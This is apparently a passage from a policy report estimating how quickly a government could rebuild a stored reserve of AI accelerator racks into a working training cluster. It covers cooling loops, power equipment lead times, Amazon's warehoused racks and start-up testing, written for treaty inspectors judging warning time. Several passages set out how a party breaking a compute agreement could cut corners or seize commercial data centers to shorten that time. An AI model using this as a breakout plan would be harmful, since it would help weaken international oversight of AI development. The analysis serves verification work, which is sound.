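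How fine the last filter should be depends on the cold plates. Vertiv's *The Circulatory System of the AI Factory* reports that some have passages 25 to 50 micrometers wide. According to Vertiv's installation guide, the permanent strainer should be rated at 10 to 50 percent of the narrowest channel's width, or 5 to 25 micrometers for a 50-micrometer passage. Lenovo's 50-micrometer filter meets that rule only if the channels are at least 100 micrometers wide. An owner of stored racks should therefore find out the channel width before buying filters, particularly if the racks come from several manufacturers.

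Manufacturers disagree about detergent. Lenovo calls chemical cleaning the most effective method, while Vertiv advises against it unless the coolant's supplier gives instructions, because residues can cause corrosion. The choice changes the time needed for each loop by a day or two. After cleaning, the crew fills the loop with purified water or PG25. Lenovo's procedure for water is to add a biocide, then enough inhibitor to protect the copper, and test a sample. If the loop will stay drained for more than 24 hours before the final filling, Vertiv suggests drying all of it to prevent bacterial growth.

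| Step for one loop | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Circulating detergent in new pipes | 24–48 hours | Tetra Tech |
| Circulating cleaner, at minimum | 4 hours | Lenovo |
| Circulating rinse water | 1¼ hours | Lenovo |
| Mixing in biocide and inhibitor | 1 hour | Lenovo |
| Running the loop with CDUs before racks arrive | 1 week | Tetra Tech |

Before racks arrive, the crew connects the CDUs to load banks, which are heaters that imitate racks, and checks whether the controls hold the coolant at a steady temperature. ASME's *Critical Cool Down* describes tests of a row CDU in which engineers simulated one pump's failure to see how the other responded, tested the leak detectors, and measured how stable the temperature was at low and high load. Rented load banks can contaminate a clean loop with dirt from earlier jobs, so Vertiv requires filters at their outlets.

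The controls also have to keep the coolant warmer than the room's dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses out of the air, or water will drip from the pipes. They adjust the pumps as racks start and stop, and send alarms to the building's staff. Testing the controls is hard to speed up because the cooling engineers and the computer engineers have to do it together. Davis (2026) writes in *Coolant distribution units can complicate commissioning*, published by the data center advisory body Uptime Institute, that best practice for testing liquid-cooled halls is still developing.

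An owner in a hurry would omit some of the tests. The Uptime Institute, quoted by Vertiv, warns that buyers are more likely to overlook one of the CDU tests when speed matters or when they are adding CDUs to an existing building. It suggests that companies building very large training clusters might rely on the manufacturer's assurances to finish a model sooner. A government breaking an agreement would have the same motive. So a low estimate of the time needed on site should include the flushing, which protects every cold plate, but not the full week of circulation or every test with load banks.

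The times in the table don't include making the pipes, so an analyst has to assume a figure for that. If a crew needs two weeks to weld and pressure-test one row, 20 crews would finish 128 rows in 14 weeks. Ten teams with flushing equipment could easily keep up with the welding crews if each team needs three days per row. Flushing and circulation for the last row would add about ten days, bringing the total to roughly 15 to 16 weeks. This assumes that facility water already reaches the hall and that every part is on site.

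Factory-made pipes would make this much faster. Data Center Frontier's *The Hidden Bottleneck*, a sponsored article, argues that the rack coolant loop is the slowest part of many projects and that standard sections, flushed and sealed at the factory, cut the wait from months to weeks. The sponsor sells such sections, but the reasoning is plausible because workers would only have to join finished pieces. If joining a row took two days, the same 20 crews would need two weeks. An owner could also store these sections next to the racks for years.

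### How long CDUs take to arrive

The wait for CDUs can be longer than all the construction. In 2025, the head of the manufacturer LiquidStack said in Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech* that demand was four to five times supply and that a large competitor was quoting a one-year wait. Nautilus' *Speed Without Sacrifice*, an undated page online by May 2026, gives the market's usual wait as 12 to 18 months and the company's own as 12 to 16 weeks. Both companies sell CDUs and benefit from making rivals look slow. Their figures suggest that a commercial buyer could wait about a year, but they are poor evidence for an average.

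Much of that year is spent waiting in the manufacturer's queue, so a government could shorten it by ordering a manufacturer to serve it first. LiquidStack was expanding its two plants to supply CDUs for 3 gigawatts of data centers, and the reserve needs only about a twentieth of that. Nautilus's 12 to 16 weeks is probably a better estimate for a priority order. A country with no domestic manufacturer would have less control over the queue, but it could take CDUs from commercial halls, or remove the racks from those halls and connect its own racks in their place.

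*Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a CDU designed to work with several generations of accelerators became available for pre-order in October 2026. Such a unit suits a stockpile because the owner can buy it before deciding which racks it will cool. Vertiv ships its CDUs dry and filled with nitrogen, as Lenovo does with its racks, so the CDUs should keep for a long time if the nitrogen doesn't leak out.

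Smaller parts seem easier to get. *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the supplier Danfoss orders more material than its customers forecast and has its distributors keep a minimum stock of hoses and couplings for rush orders, though it also describes growing pressure on the supply chain. An order for 2,800 rack hoses could use up a distributor's stock, but other manufacturers can make hoses more easily than a megawatt CDU.

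If the owner has stored CDUs, pumps and clean pipe as well as accelerators, all these waits disappear, which could shorten the site time by a year.

### What 45 °C water makes unnecessary

Older data centers often chilled water to below 10 °C. Lenovo allows coolant to enter a GB300 rack at up to 45 °C, because a cold plate sits directly on the chip and needs only a modest temperature difference to draw the heat out. Warm coolant makes it much easier to release the heat outdoors, since heat flows unaided from water to any cooler air.

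Gigabyte rates its CDUs at a difference of 4 °C between the facility water coming in and the coolant going out to the racks, so 45 °C coolant requires facility water no warmer than 41 °C. If a dry cooler can bring the water to within 8 °C of the outdoor air, which is a reasonable assumption, the site needs no chiller for the coolant until the outdoor air reaches 33 °C. Larger or additional dry coolers would raise this limit by a few degrees.

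NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that the company's design for the newer Rubin systems might need chillers for roughly 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours, in some climates. An owner without chillers could slow the cluster down during those hours, or start in autumn and install chillers before the next summer. The method helps less in a hot desert, though NVIDIA expects that even some warmer places might need chillers only a few days a year.

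This could avoid the need to buy chillers for 165 megawatts of heat. It would also save electricity, since chillers that move five units of heat per unit of electricity would draw 33 megawatts to cool that load. Dry coolers also avoid another possible delay, which is arranging a water supply. NVIDIA says conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, which averages about 50 liters a second for 165 megawatts. A remote site might need a new pipeline or wells to supply that much.

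Warm coolant leaves most of the other work unchanged. The racks still need CDUs, both loops, pumps and outdoor coils, and crews still have to weld, flush and test this equipment. Coolant flow across 1,400 racks totals 182 cubic meters a minute. If each dry cooler rejects one megawatt, the site would need 165 of them, each with pipes, fans and open ground around it.

Coolant at 45 °C also doesn't remove the heat that a GB300 rack puts into the air. Lenovo allows intake air of 10 to 35 °C for the compute trays, so the hall needs air conditioning or a good supply of outdoor air to remove those 25 megawatts. One Lenovo design that captures all of a rack's heat uses 40 °C facility water for the cold plates and a second loop at 17 °C for radiators in the racks' rear doors. In most climates, the second loop needs a chiller for at least part of the year. The 45 °C coolant therefore reduces the GB300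 owner's chilled load from 190 megawatts to about 25. NVIDIA's claim that the room can be warm holds for Rubin racks, which have no fans and don't depend on cool air.

### How cooling mistakes show

Debris first causes problems by blocking cold plates. If one plate loses half its flow, the coolant through it warms by about 28 °C instead of 14 °C. Coolant supplied at 45 °C then leaves the plate at 73 °C, well above QCT's limit for the rack as a whole, and the GPU throttles (slows down). Coolant supplied at 25 °C would leave at 53 °C, and the GPU might run normally. Chilled water can therefore mask a dirty loop, and an owner who doesn't flush the loop thoroughly may need chillers that warm coolant was meant to make unnecessary.

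A blockage in one cold plate is hard to find with a flow meter on the rack, because one of 72 GPUs losing half its coolant changes the total flow by less than 1 percent. Staff have to compare the temperatures of individual chips under load. If a single GPU is hot, its cold plate may be blocked or in poor contact with the chip. If many GPUs across a row get hotter over several days, the more likely cause is dirt or bacteria in the shared loop. Racks that have sat idle while connected to a loop are a particular risk, because particles settle in their hoses and enter the cold plates when the flow returns. Vertiv describes filters at each rack as a last protection against this, though few sites install them because of their cost.

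Corrosion takes longer to appear. Lenovo says pitting, in which small spots on a copper tube corrode until it leaks, typically causes failures after about two years. Aluminum parts can corrode even without touching copper, because copper dissolved in the coolant settles on them. Scale, a hard mineral deposit, also builds up gradually and insulates the metal from the coolant. Lenovo attributes more failures to poor coolant maintenance than to any other cause, but a party that wants a few months of training could neglect the coolant's chemistry and finish before the damage stopped it.

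Leaks can appear on the first day or after years. In Meta's racks, sensors monitor the cold plates, trays, manifolds and floor. For a small leak, the system reports the fault and staff swap the tray, but for a leak in the rack itself, the system shuts off power and coolant. An owner could disable these shutdowns to keep a job running, but would risk losing a whole rack to a leak that would otherwise have destroyed only one tray.

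## Providing electrical power

Electricity usually takes longer to obtain than anything else a site needs. The example reserve needs about 200 megawatts whether it is stored as racks or as servers, but racks draw that power in far fewer places, which limits the existing buildings that can supply it.

### From the grid to the chip

A utility sends power over long distances at high voltage because a higher voltage needs less current, and wires lose energy in proportion to the square of the current. At 138,000 volts, a common level for American transmission lines, 190 megawatts takes about 800 amperes per wire. Large transformers in a substation next to the data center lower the voltage to between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. Smaller transformers beside the halls lower it again, often to 415 or 480 volts. The current also passes through switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers that can cut off a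 faulty section while the rest keeps running. Most sites also have batteries and backup generators. A site that makes its own electricity replaces the transmission line with turbines or engines but still needs most of the other equipment.

An enclosed set of metal bars called a busway runs above each row of racks, and heavy cables connect it to the power shelves. Lenovo lists two wiring arrangements for its shelves, one for 311 to 528 volts and one for 180 to 305, with an input current of 60 amperes. At 415 volts, a shelf delivering its full 33 kilowatts needs only about 46 amperes. Some older American halls supply 208 volts, at which 60 amperes carries less than 22 kilowatts. If the 60-ampere limit also applies at that voltage, eight shelves would be enough for a GB300 rack, but the six in Lenovo's cheaper configuration would fall slightly short.

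The shelves feed direct current to the busbar at 50 volts, so delivering 136 kilowatts takes 2,720 amperes, almost twice the 1,400 amperes Lenovo rates the bar for. The rack probably stays within the rating because it has shelves at both the top and the bottom, so no part of the bar carries much more than half the current. Someone building a replacement cabinet for stored trays would have to copy this arrangement and keep the supply between 47.5 and 51.5 volts, the only range the trays accept. Circuits in each tray lower the voltage in steps to the roughly one volt that a GPU's core uses.

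### Why one rack has several power figures

Published figures for an NVL72 rack range from 120 to 155 kilowatts. TechRadar gave the lowest figure in 2024 for the GB200 version, before Nvidia had shipped any. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, then designed a hall for up to 132 kilowatts per GB200 rack, according to Data Center Dynamics. A later Schneider design allows up to 142 kilowatts per GB300 rack. Lenovo rates its GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, although its figures for the heat removed by liquid and air add up to 136.

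The figures differ partly because the GB300 has more powerful GPUs than the GB200, and partly because of where the engineer measures. Shelves that lose 3 percent of their power in conversion have to draw 136 kilowatts to deliver 132. Four of the rack's eight shelves can supply exactly 132 kilowatts, so that figure may also describe the power that remains if the rack has two separate feeds and one fails.

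The highest figure, 155 kilowatts, is Lenovo's for short peaks. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate and then wait for data in unison, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with them. NVIDIA tested new power shelves that store a little energy to smooth these swings, and they cut peak demand on the grid by 30 percent while a language model was training. The shelves belong to the GB300 generation, but NVIDIA tested them in a GB200 rack, so an owner of older racks could probably swap them in. This would help most at a site that runs on its own generators, where sudden swings in load can disturb the voltage.

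Designers of a hall also have to plan power for equipment outside the racks. In a reference design for GB200 clusters, NVIDIA (2025) plans 1,200 kilowatts for each group of eight racks, or 150 kilowatts per rack. At 132 kilowatts each, the racks account for 1,056 kilowatts. The other 144 probably cover the network switches and management computers that serve the group, plus some margin. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* describes a hall for three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each, or 48 racks in total, at 157 kilowatts per rack.

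| Power per rack | What it describes | For 1,400 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | Early figure for the GB200 | 168 MW |
| 132 kW | Design limit for a GB200 hall | 185 MW |
| 136 kW | GB300 in normal use | 190 MW |
| 150 kW | GB200 with its share of other equipment | 210 MW |
| 155 kW | GB300 at short peaks | 217 MW |
| 157 kW | GB300 hall, averaged over its racks | 220 MW |

The racks draw 190 megawatts and other equipment adds 20, so they need a hall that can supply about 210 megawatts. The 12,600 eight-GPU servers draw 183 megawatts and, with the same other equipment, need a hall that can supply about 203. The power draw of the two storage forms therefore differs by about 4 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in the figures. If cooling and electrical losses add 10 to 25 percent, the grid connection for the racks has to carry roughly 230 to 260 megawatts.

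### Which existing buildings can supply the power

A hall may have enough total power for NVL72 racks but be unable to deliver enough to each one. A hypothetical hall might have 12 megawatts for computers, divided among 1,200 cabinet positions of 10 kilowatts each. Its total power would be enough for 88 NVL72 racks with 6,336 GPUs, or 827 eight-GPU servers with 6,616. But each server needs the supply of two positions, and each rack needs the supply of 14. Electricians could power the servers by combining neighboring circuits and leaving some positions empty. To power the racks, they would have to install new busways and breakers, because no cable in the hall was designed to bring 136 kilowatts to one place.

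A row of eight NVL72 racks, with its share of other equipment, needs 1.2 megawatts, or about 1,670 amperes at 415 volts. A row of 20 ordinary cabinets at 8 kilowatts each needs about 220 amperes. Eight-GPU servers place fewer demands on the wiring. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, part of a design guide for the older DGX H100, notes that components certified for 200 to 240 volts can be used in data centers worldwide.

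An owner of servers can therefore choose from many more buildings, though few are large enough for the whole reserve. Fortune (2025) described a finished data center in Santa Clara, California, whose four floors stood empty while its owner, Stack Infrastructure, waited for power. The building's brochure offered 12 megawatts immediately and room to expand to 48. At 150 kilowatts per rack, 12 megawatts would run 80 racks, or less than 6 percent of the reserve. Even at 48 megawatts per building, the reserve would need more than four such buildings.

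Former factories and Bitcoin mines are other candidates. A large aluminum smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so a closed one may still have the substation and transmission lines that a cluster needs. Bitcoin mines also have large power feeds, but many are just sheds with fans. They would suit air-cooled servers better than racks, though the servers would still need cleaner and cooler air than mining machines do.

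### How long electrical equipment takes to arrive

In the second quarter of 2025, average waits were about 128 weeks (roughly two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect a power plant's generators to the grid, according to an industry survey reported by Power Magazine. Installing complete racks, by comparison, takes two to six weeks. The reserve would need only three or four large transformers of 100 megawatts each, but without them the rest of the site would have no power. The smaller transformers beside the halls are more ordinary products, but the reserve would need 105 of them at 2 megawatts each.

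The wait for a grid connection varies more than the wait for any machine, because it depends on how much spare capacity the local lines have. Stack sought planning approval for its Santa Clara building in 2021, and its agreement with the utility covers power that comes online through 2027. In Memphis, xAI had its first new substation within about a year. Texas has a longer queue than either place. Its grid operator, ERCOT, counted about 474 gigawatts of requests from large users in June 2026, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but the utility still has to study them.

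Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an October 2026 interview that the company has to invest in data center buildings two years ahead but can order servers and network equipment only a few months ahead (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). The table puts these figures together. The entries marked as assumptions are planning values that an analyst should replace with quotes from suppliers.

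| Item | Wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | Average, mid-2025 |
| Transformer for a power plant | 144 weeks | Average, mid-2025 |
| Grid connection | About 1 to 6 years | Memphis and Santa Clara |
| Data center building | About 2 years | Amazon, 2026 |
| Switchgear | 1 year | Assumption |
| Large diesel generators | 1 to 2 years | Assumption |
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 6 years | Assumption |
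| Servers and network equipment | A few months | Amazon, 2026 |

It is harder to say how many projects these waits have stopped. Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* repeated a widely shared account that blamed shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to an April Bloomberg article that had not led with it, and urged analysts to check each project's filings instead. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells that kind of research, but the advice is sound. An inspector needs the order and delivery dates for one site, because a national average can be wrong by years in either direction.

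### Ways to get power sooner

The fastest way to get 210 megawatts is to use an existing data center that already has that much power. Amazon operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centers in the United States, according to Cleanview Research, so the reserve would need 1.5 percent of one company's capacity. Freeing that capacity would require the company to break contracts with its customers. A government could order it to do so, then replace the old computers with the stored ones. With eight-GPU servers, this might take little more than the two to seven weeks needed for the hardware work. With racks, the owner would also have to add busways and coolant loops, unless the hall already held similar racks. The long waits in the table are therefore a poor safeguard against a country with many large data centers, though they could be effective against a country with few.

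Generators are the next option. Colossus ran on temporary ones until its substation was ready. Diesel engines use about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 230 megawatts would burn nearly 1.4 million liters a day, or about 46 tanker trucks at 30,000 liters each. Few owners could sustain that for a training run of several months, but diesel could cover the weeks before a gas pipeline or grid connection is ready. Existing data centers have many diesel generators that rarely run. Jassy said Amazon uses its own about 10 hours a year, for maintenance. A government could have such backup generators carry a campus's normal load temporarily and send the grid power to the accelerators, although the engines wear out quickly in continuous use.

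An owner can also leave out spare equipment. NVIDIA's reference design calls for a data center in which no single failure stops the power and technicians can service any part without a shutdown. According to SemiAnalysis, some government facilities follow a stricter standard. Training can do without much of this protection because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume after an outage. Some halls have two electrical paths, each able to carry the full load. If the operator used both at once, the hall could distribute up to twice as much power, provided the utility could supply it and the cooling could remove the heat.

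A site can also run more GPUs on the power it has by running them below full power. Administrators can set a power limit on each GPU, which usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power. Suppose a site has only 150 of the 210 megawatts. Its owner could run about 1,000 racks at full power or all 1,400 with a limit. With the limit, a training job could start across the whole cluster, which ends the reassembly time by definition, even if the remaining power were still years away. An analyst who waits for a site to reach 210 megawatts before counting it as ready would therefore overestimate the warning time.

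The owner could instead split the reserve among several sites with 20 or 50 spare megawatts each, or buy the equipment with long delivery times in advance. Transformers and switchgear keep for many years in dry storage, and a large transformer costs a few million dollars, a tiny fraction of the accelerators' cost. Three or four spare transformers in a utility's yard would look ordinary and could save two years.

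### Amazon's stored racks

Based on internal emails from August, Business Insider reported in October 2026 that Amazon was putting complete GB300 racks into warehouses because some of its data centers could not power them. According to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), some sites of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had space for more racks but too little electricity to turn them on.

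The racks arrived under a new procedure called Early Rack Receipt. AWS used to take ownership of a rack only when it was finished and at a data center, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. It now takes ownership and pays earlier. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) attributes the change to fear that the scarce hardware would otherwise go to someone else. Jassy's point about timing implies that Amazon gave up the option to wait. A company that orders servers a few months ahead can hold off until it knows when a building will be ready, provided it can still get the servers.

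AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August and $3 billion more each month after that "for the foreseeable future". ServeTheHome uses a price of about $3.7 million for a GB200 rack and somewhat more for a GB300. At an assumed $4 million per GB300 rack, the August deliveries would be 1,250 racks with 90,000 GPUs, nearly as many as in the example reserve. Each later month would bring 750 more racks. To install them as they arrived, Amazon would have to open about 110 megawatts of powered space a month for these racks alone. These counts are rough because Amazon negotiates its own prices. They also cover only expected deliveries, and nobody has published how many racks went into storage.

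An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company regularly keeps finished hardware nearby until its sites are ready, and called this "best business practice". One of the emails included a complaint that a team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers, but the spokesperson denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan. These accounts may both be true, because storing racks nearby for a few weeks is sensible logistics but becomes a problem if the power is a year late. The reports give no waiting times for the racks.

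Other details make it more likely that the power shortage is real. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese account of the same documents, describes an internal AWS dashboard for power that the company has secured but might lose. The dashboard tracks congested transmission lines, demands to cut consumption, and contracts under which Amazon forfeits its share of the grid if a project misses a deadline. In West Texas, electricians and plumbers are so scarce that Amazon is paying to house them for the two or three years until a project is finished. The same account puts the rent of a B200 GPU at about $6 an hour, so 72 of them would earn about $300,000 a month. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to install every rack as soon as it can, and would be unlikely to leave racks in storage if it had the power to run them.

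The case is good evidence that storing complete racks doesn't shorten reassembly when the site isn't ready. Amazon had the racks, skilled crews, Nvidia's support and the floor space, but still had to wait. The case also means that an inspector who finds a thousand racks in a warehouse can't assume the owner is preparing a breach, because an ordinary company may store that many for its own reasons.

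The case is much weaker evidence about long storage. The racks were new, and Amazon had held the August ones for about two months at the time of the report. A treaty reserve might be stored for five years, long enough for seals to harden, batteries to run down and Nvidia to stop supporting the firmware. Amazon has not said whether its racks contain coolant or nitrogen, what share of them fail when first switched on, or how many days pass between the arrival of power and the first job. This information would be more useful to an inspector than the value of the stock, and Amazon probably already has it.

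Microsoft had described the same limit a year earlier. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was power, not a surplus of computing capacity, and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the shortage of recent years had been in space and power. Nadella did not say how many chips Microsoft had stored or in what form, so his remarks add little about storage, but they do show that Amazon's difficulty was not the result of one company's bad planning.

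### How 800-volt racks could depend more on their site

An NVL72 rack contains its own power shelves, so it can run wherever the building supplies enough ordinary alternating current. Nvidia is moving toward racks that take 800-volt direct current from outside, because a higher voltage reduces the current in the busbar. A one-megawatt rack would need 20,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. In the same conductor, the lower current would produce 1/256 as much heat.

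NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes two kinds of equipment for supplying 800-volt power. One is a power center for dedicated AI sites, expected in 2027, that supplies up to 2 megawatts to a row through an overhead busway. The other is a larger unit for new buildings that converts grid power to 800 volts in a single step. An ordinary data center has neither, so a country that stored racks built for 800 volts could not connect them to an existing hall as it could an NVL72, even if the hall had enough power and cooling.

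*Liquid Cooling is Coming to the Power Shelf* (Miller, 2026) describes a 110-kilowatt liquid-cooled power shelf that NVIDIA and the Chinese company Megmeet are developing. It has no fans, because NVIDIA expects air cooling to fail as rack power approaches 750 kilowatts to one megawatt. The shelves can stand in separate power racks, which need coolant pipes just as the computers do. A hall with air-cooled electrical equipment would need more pipework before it could use them.

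Converters can also make up for much of what a building lacks. More than 80 companies are making equipment to NVIDIA's 800-volt specifications, so an owner could buy converters from several suppliers and store them beside the racks. Removing the fans might make some sites easier to build, because fully liquid-cooled racks are easier to put in shipping containers, as an NVIDIA engineer told Miller's audience. A country could fit containers with racks, converters and pumps years in advance, and would then need only level ground with a strong power supply and a way to release the heat.

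## Starting the cluster and repairing faults

Once the servers or racks have power and cooling, a team still has to make them work as one computer. It updates the firmware, tests the hardware in larger and larger groups, and finishes with a training job on the whole cluster. For the example reserve, this start-up work probably takes a practiced team two to three weeks and a new team up to two months. Broken GPUs add less delay than you might expect from their number, because the operator can leave most of them out of the first job.

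### The order of tests

Teams start with the smallest units because a fault is easiest to find there. A bad GPU takes minutes to identify in a single server, but in a job on 100,800 GPUs it may show up only as a general slowdown.

| Step | Faults it detects |
|---|---|
| Firmware alignment | Failed updates, versions that don't work together |
| Single-GPU tests | Bad memory, low clock speed, overheating |
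| NVLink tests in a server or rack | Damaged connectors or cables, failed switches |
| Network link tests | Dirty or broken fiber, cables in the wrong port |
| Storage tests | Slow or unreachable file systems |
| Collective-communication tests | Slow links and bad settings that appear only with many GPUs |
| Burn-in | Parts that fail after hours of heat, weak power or cooling |
| Trial training job | Problems that appear only when everything runs together |

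NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* gives a strict order for firmware updates. On a compute tray, administrators update the management controller, cut and restore the power, update the compute boards, and cut the power again. A switch tray needs three updates, each followed by a reboot, and then a new operating system. All nine switch trays in a rack have to match. The team can update many racks at once, so the whole reserve might take only a few days once the procedure works on one rack. Racks from different production dates would take longer because they start with different versions.

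Two ordinary servers, called head nodes, then install the operating system on every tray over the network. The installation software needs an activated license that includes the network addresses of both head nodes. An owner who has lost Nvidia's support could use free tools instead, but would have to adapt them. If the owner hasn't kept the inventory file that the factory supplies with each rack, administrators have to enter the reserve's 49,000 trays and power shelves by hand, though they can copy most of the settings.

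RDP, a hardware seller, recommends running Nvidia's diagnostic program on each GPU and checking the GPU's count of memory errors. The next step is to run a heavy calculation on each server for several hours. This also finds assembly mistakes, such as an improperly seated card that connects at half its normal width. An owner who has just built servers from loose chips should expect more of these mistakes than an owner who stored working servers.

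NVLink tests measure how fast the GPUs in one server or rack exchange data. In an NVL72, they also show whether the cable cartridges or switch trays shifted in transport. ASUS tests complete Vera Rubin racks before shipping them, as other manufacturers probably do, but passing a factory test is weak evidence that the connectors still work after a truck ride and years in a warehouse.

### Installing and testing the network

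About 100,000 of the cluster network's roughly 300,000 cables plug into the servers or racks, and the labor estimates for installing those units already include connecting them. The other 200,000 run between switches. If each takes ten minutes to lay, clean and connect, the work comes to about 33,000 hours, or 21 working days for 200 people. This work adds to start-up time only if the owner begins it late.

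Racks also need cables for storage and management traffic. According to NVIDIA, the cards for this traffic in a GB200 tray have four ports in total, so the reserve needs 100,800 more cables. GB300 trays use half as many.

Technicians then check the light strength in each fiber and count transmission errors. Software compares the device at the far end of each cable with the plan to find cables in the wrong port. If 1 percent of the 300,000 cables need attention and each takes half an hour, 50 technicians could fix them in four working days.

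The cluster also needs shared storage for training data and for checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which a job resumes after a fault. A checkpoint of a two-trillion-parameter model, at about 14 bytes per parameter, would be 28 terabytes. Saving it would take almost five minutes at a write speed of 100 gigabytes a second, and half a minute at ten times that speed. A first job could do without shared storage by training on random data and saving to the drives in each tray, so an inspector should not assume that a hall without a large storage system cannot start.

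### Tests on many GPUs at once

In collective communication, many GPUs exchange data in one coordinated step. In an "all-reduce", every GPU contributes a set of numbers and receives the total. Training repeats such steps constantly, and each one is only as fast as its slowest link. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Cluster Communication with NCCL Tests* describes a procedure that tests a single server, then a full rack, then several racks. If a test across all 1,400 racks is slow, the team can split them in half, test each half, and repeat with the slow half. If only one rack is bad, 11 rounds are enough to find it.

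Burn-in runs the hardware at full load long enough for weak parts to fail. Running the whole cluster this way also tests the building, which has to deliver full power and remove all the heat for the first time. The recommended length varies widely. Nvidia's standard stress test takes 20 minutes, while Mentat's *Six hours off the truck*, a page from a news aggregator, gives 147 hours for a Vera Rubin rack. CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran the rack, did not include that figure in its announcement. An owner in a hurry would probably choose a length near the short end and deal with later failures during training.

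A cluster can pass its tests and still train slowly. NVIDIA reports that customers' clusters routinely run 8 to 12 percent slower than its own reference clusters with identical hardware. On one GB300 cluster the gap was 31 percent, but it appeared only at 512 GPUs, and individual servers looked healthy. The main cause was a network setting, and changing it from 1 to 4 cut the time for one training step on NVIDIA's reference cluster from 1.09 to 0.83 seconds. On a B200 cluster, training ran 13 to 53 percent slower because the training software could not access a file describing the network. The communication tests had passed because engineers ran them outside that software.

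These problems are why a trial job comes last. NVIDIA's *Validation Results* lists certifications that each combine communication tests with real training, though on only two to eight machines. But a cluster running below normal speed can still train a model. At 12 percent below normal speed, a 100-day training run would take about 114 days, which a government leaving an agreement might well accept. The government could tune the cluster after training has begun, so an inspector should not add weeks of tuning to the warning time.

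### How much experience helps

The best measured comparison of experienced and new teams comes from a very small cluster. *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (Principled Technologies, 2026) reports setup times for two servers with eight H200 GPUs each, two ordinary servers and the switches. Engineers who knew servers and networks well but had never deployed an AI cluster took 53 hours and 15 minutes. A Dell technician took 8 hours and 11 minutes. Dell paid for the study, and the technician's time excludes assembly and testing at Dell's factory. Excluding planning, preparation, racking and cabling, the engineers still took 25 hours and the technician five.

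The new team spent much of its time on mistakes it would make only once. It wrote the installation drive in the wrong format, and an update recommended in Nvidia's guide broke the software on the head node. A firewall or address fault blocked some downloads, so the engineers carried the files over on a USB stick. A team that solves these problems on two servers doesn't have to solve them again on the other 12,598. Inexperience therefore adds a few weeks to starting a large cluster, rather than making it take five times as long.

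A practiced team would need 16 days, assuming three days for firmware and software, two for tests within servers and racks, four for network faults, and a week for collective tests, burn-in and trial jobs. The upper figure of two months includes several weeks for a new team to learn the tools and find faults that appear only at full scale. A team that has rehearsed on a few racks would need much less time.

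### One fault in a server or a rack

An ordinary GPU fault can remove fewer GPUs from a job in an NVL72 rack than in an eight-GPU server. In the rack, the operator can shut down one compute tray and lose four GPUs, while taking the server out of the job loses all eight.

Faults in shared parts are worse because they can stop a whole rack or more. Losing one NVLink switch tray removes two of each GPU's 18 links. If the control software can work around the missing tray, the rack keeps up to 89 percent of its NVLink bandwidth. Otherwise, all 72 GPUs stop until someone replaces the tray. A leak in a coolant manifold also stops the whole rack, and a failed row CDU can stop 11 racks with 792 GPUs. Power faults are less disruptive because, according to NVIDIA, technicians can swap a power supply while the rack runs, as long as four of the rack's eight power shelves are healthy.

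Valves can limit how far a coolant fault spreads. CoreWeave built a valve assembly for its Vera Rubin racks that measures flow, pressure and leaks, and can cut one rack off from the shared loop while its neighbors keep running. CoreWeave's software also automatically replaces unhealthy machines in a job. An owner without these tools would have to do more of this work by hand.

Operators can plan for failures by using only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeping two trays as spares. Training software usually divides work evenly, and 64 divides more conveniently than 72. CoreWeave may have done this in a benchmark described in its *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*. The benchmark used 8,192 GB300 GPUs, which is exactly 128 racks at 64 per rack but not a whole number of racks at 72. At 64 per rack, the reserve would supply 89,600 GPUs to a job and hold back 11,200 as spares.

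A rack whose NVLink switches have failed may still be somewhat useful. Nvidia's certifications for GB200 and GB300 include successful training runs with NVLink between trays turned off, so that data had to travel over the ordinary network. Turning the links off in software is not quite the same as missing the switches, but these runs make it more likely that loose trays could train together, at lower efficiency.

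### The early GB200 racks

In November 2024, The Information reported that the first NVL72 racks overheated and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. In January 2025, it reported that the first shipments also had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Microsoft had planned to put at least 50,000 Blackwell GPUs in Phoenix, but as delays grew, OpenAI asked it for older Hopper GPUs instead. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that suppliers had solved the main problems, including overheating, leaks and software bugs.

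That is a delay of about six months from the first deliveries, although some racks worked much earlier. Large training runs took longer. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed one on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and operators were still working on reliability. The press accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and give no failure rates, so they are better evidence of which faults occurred than of how common they were.

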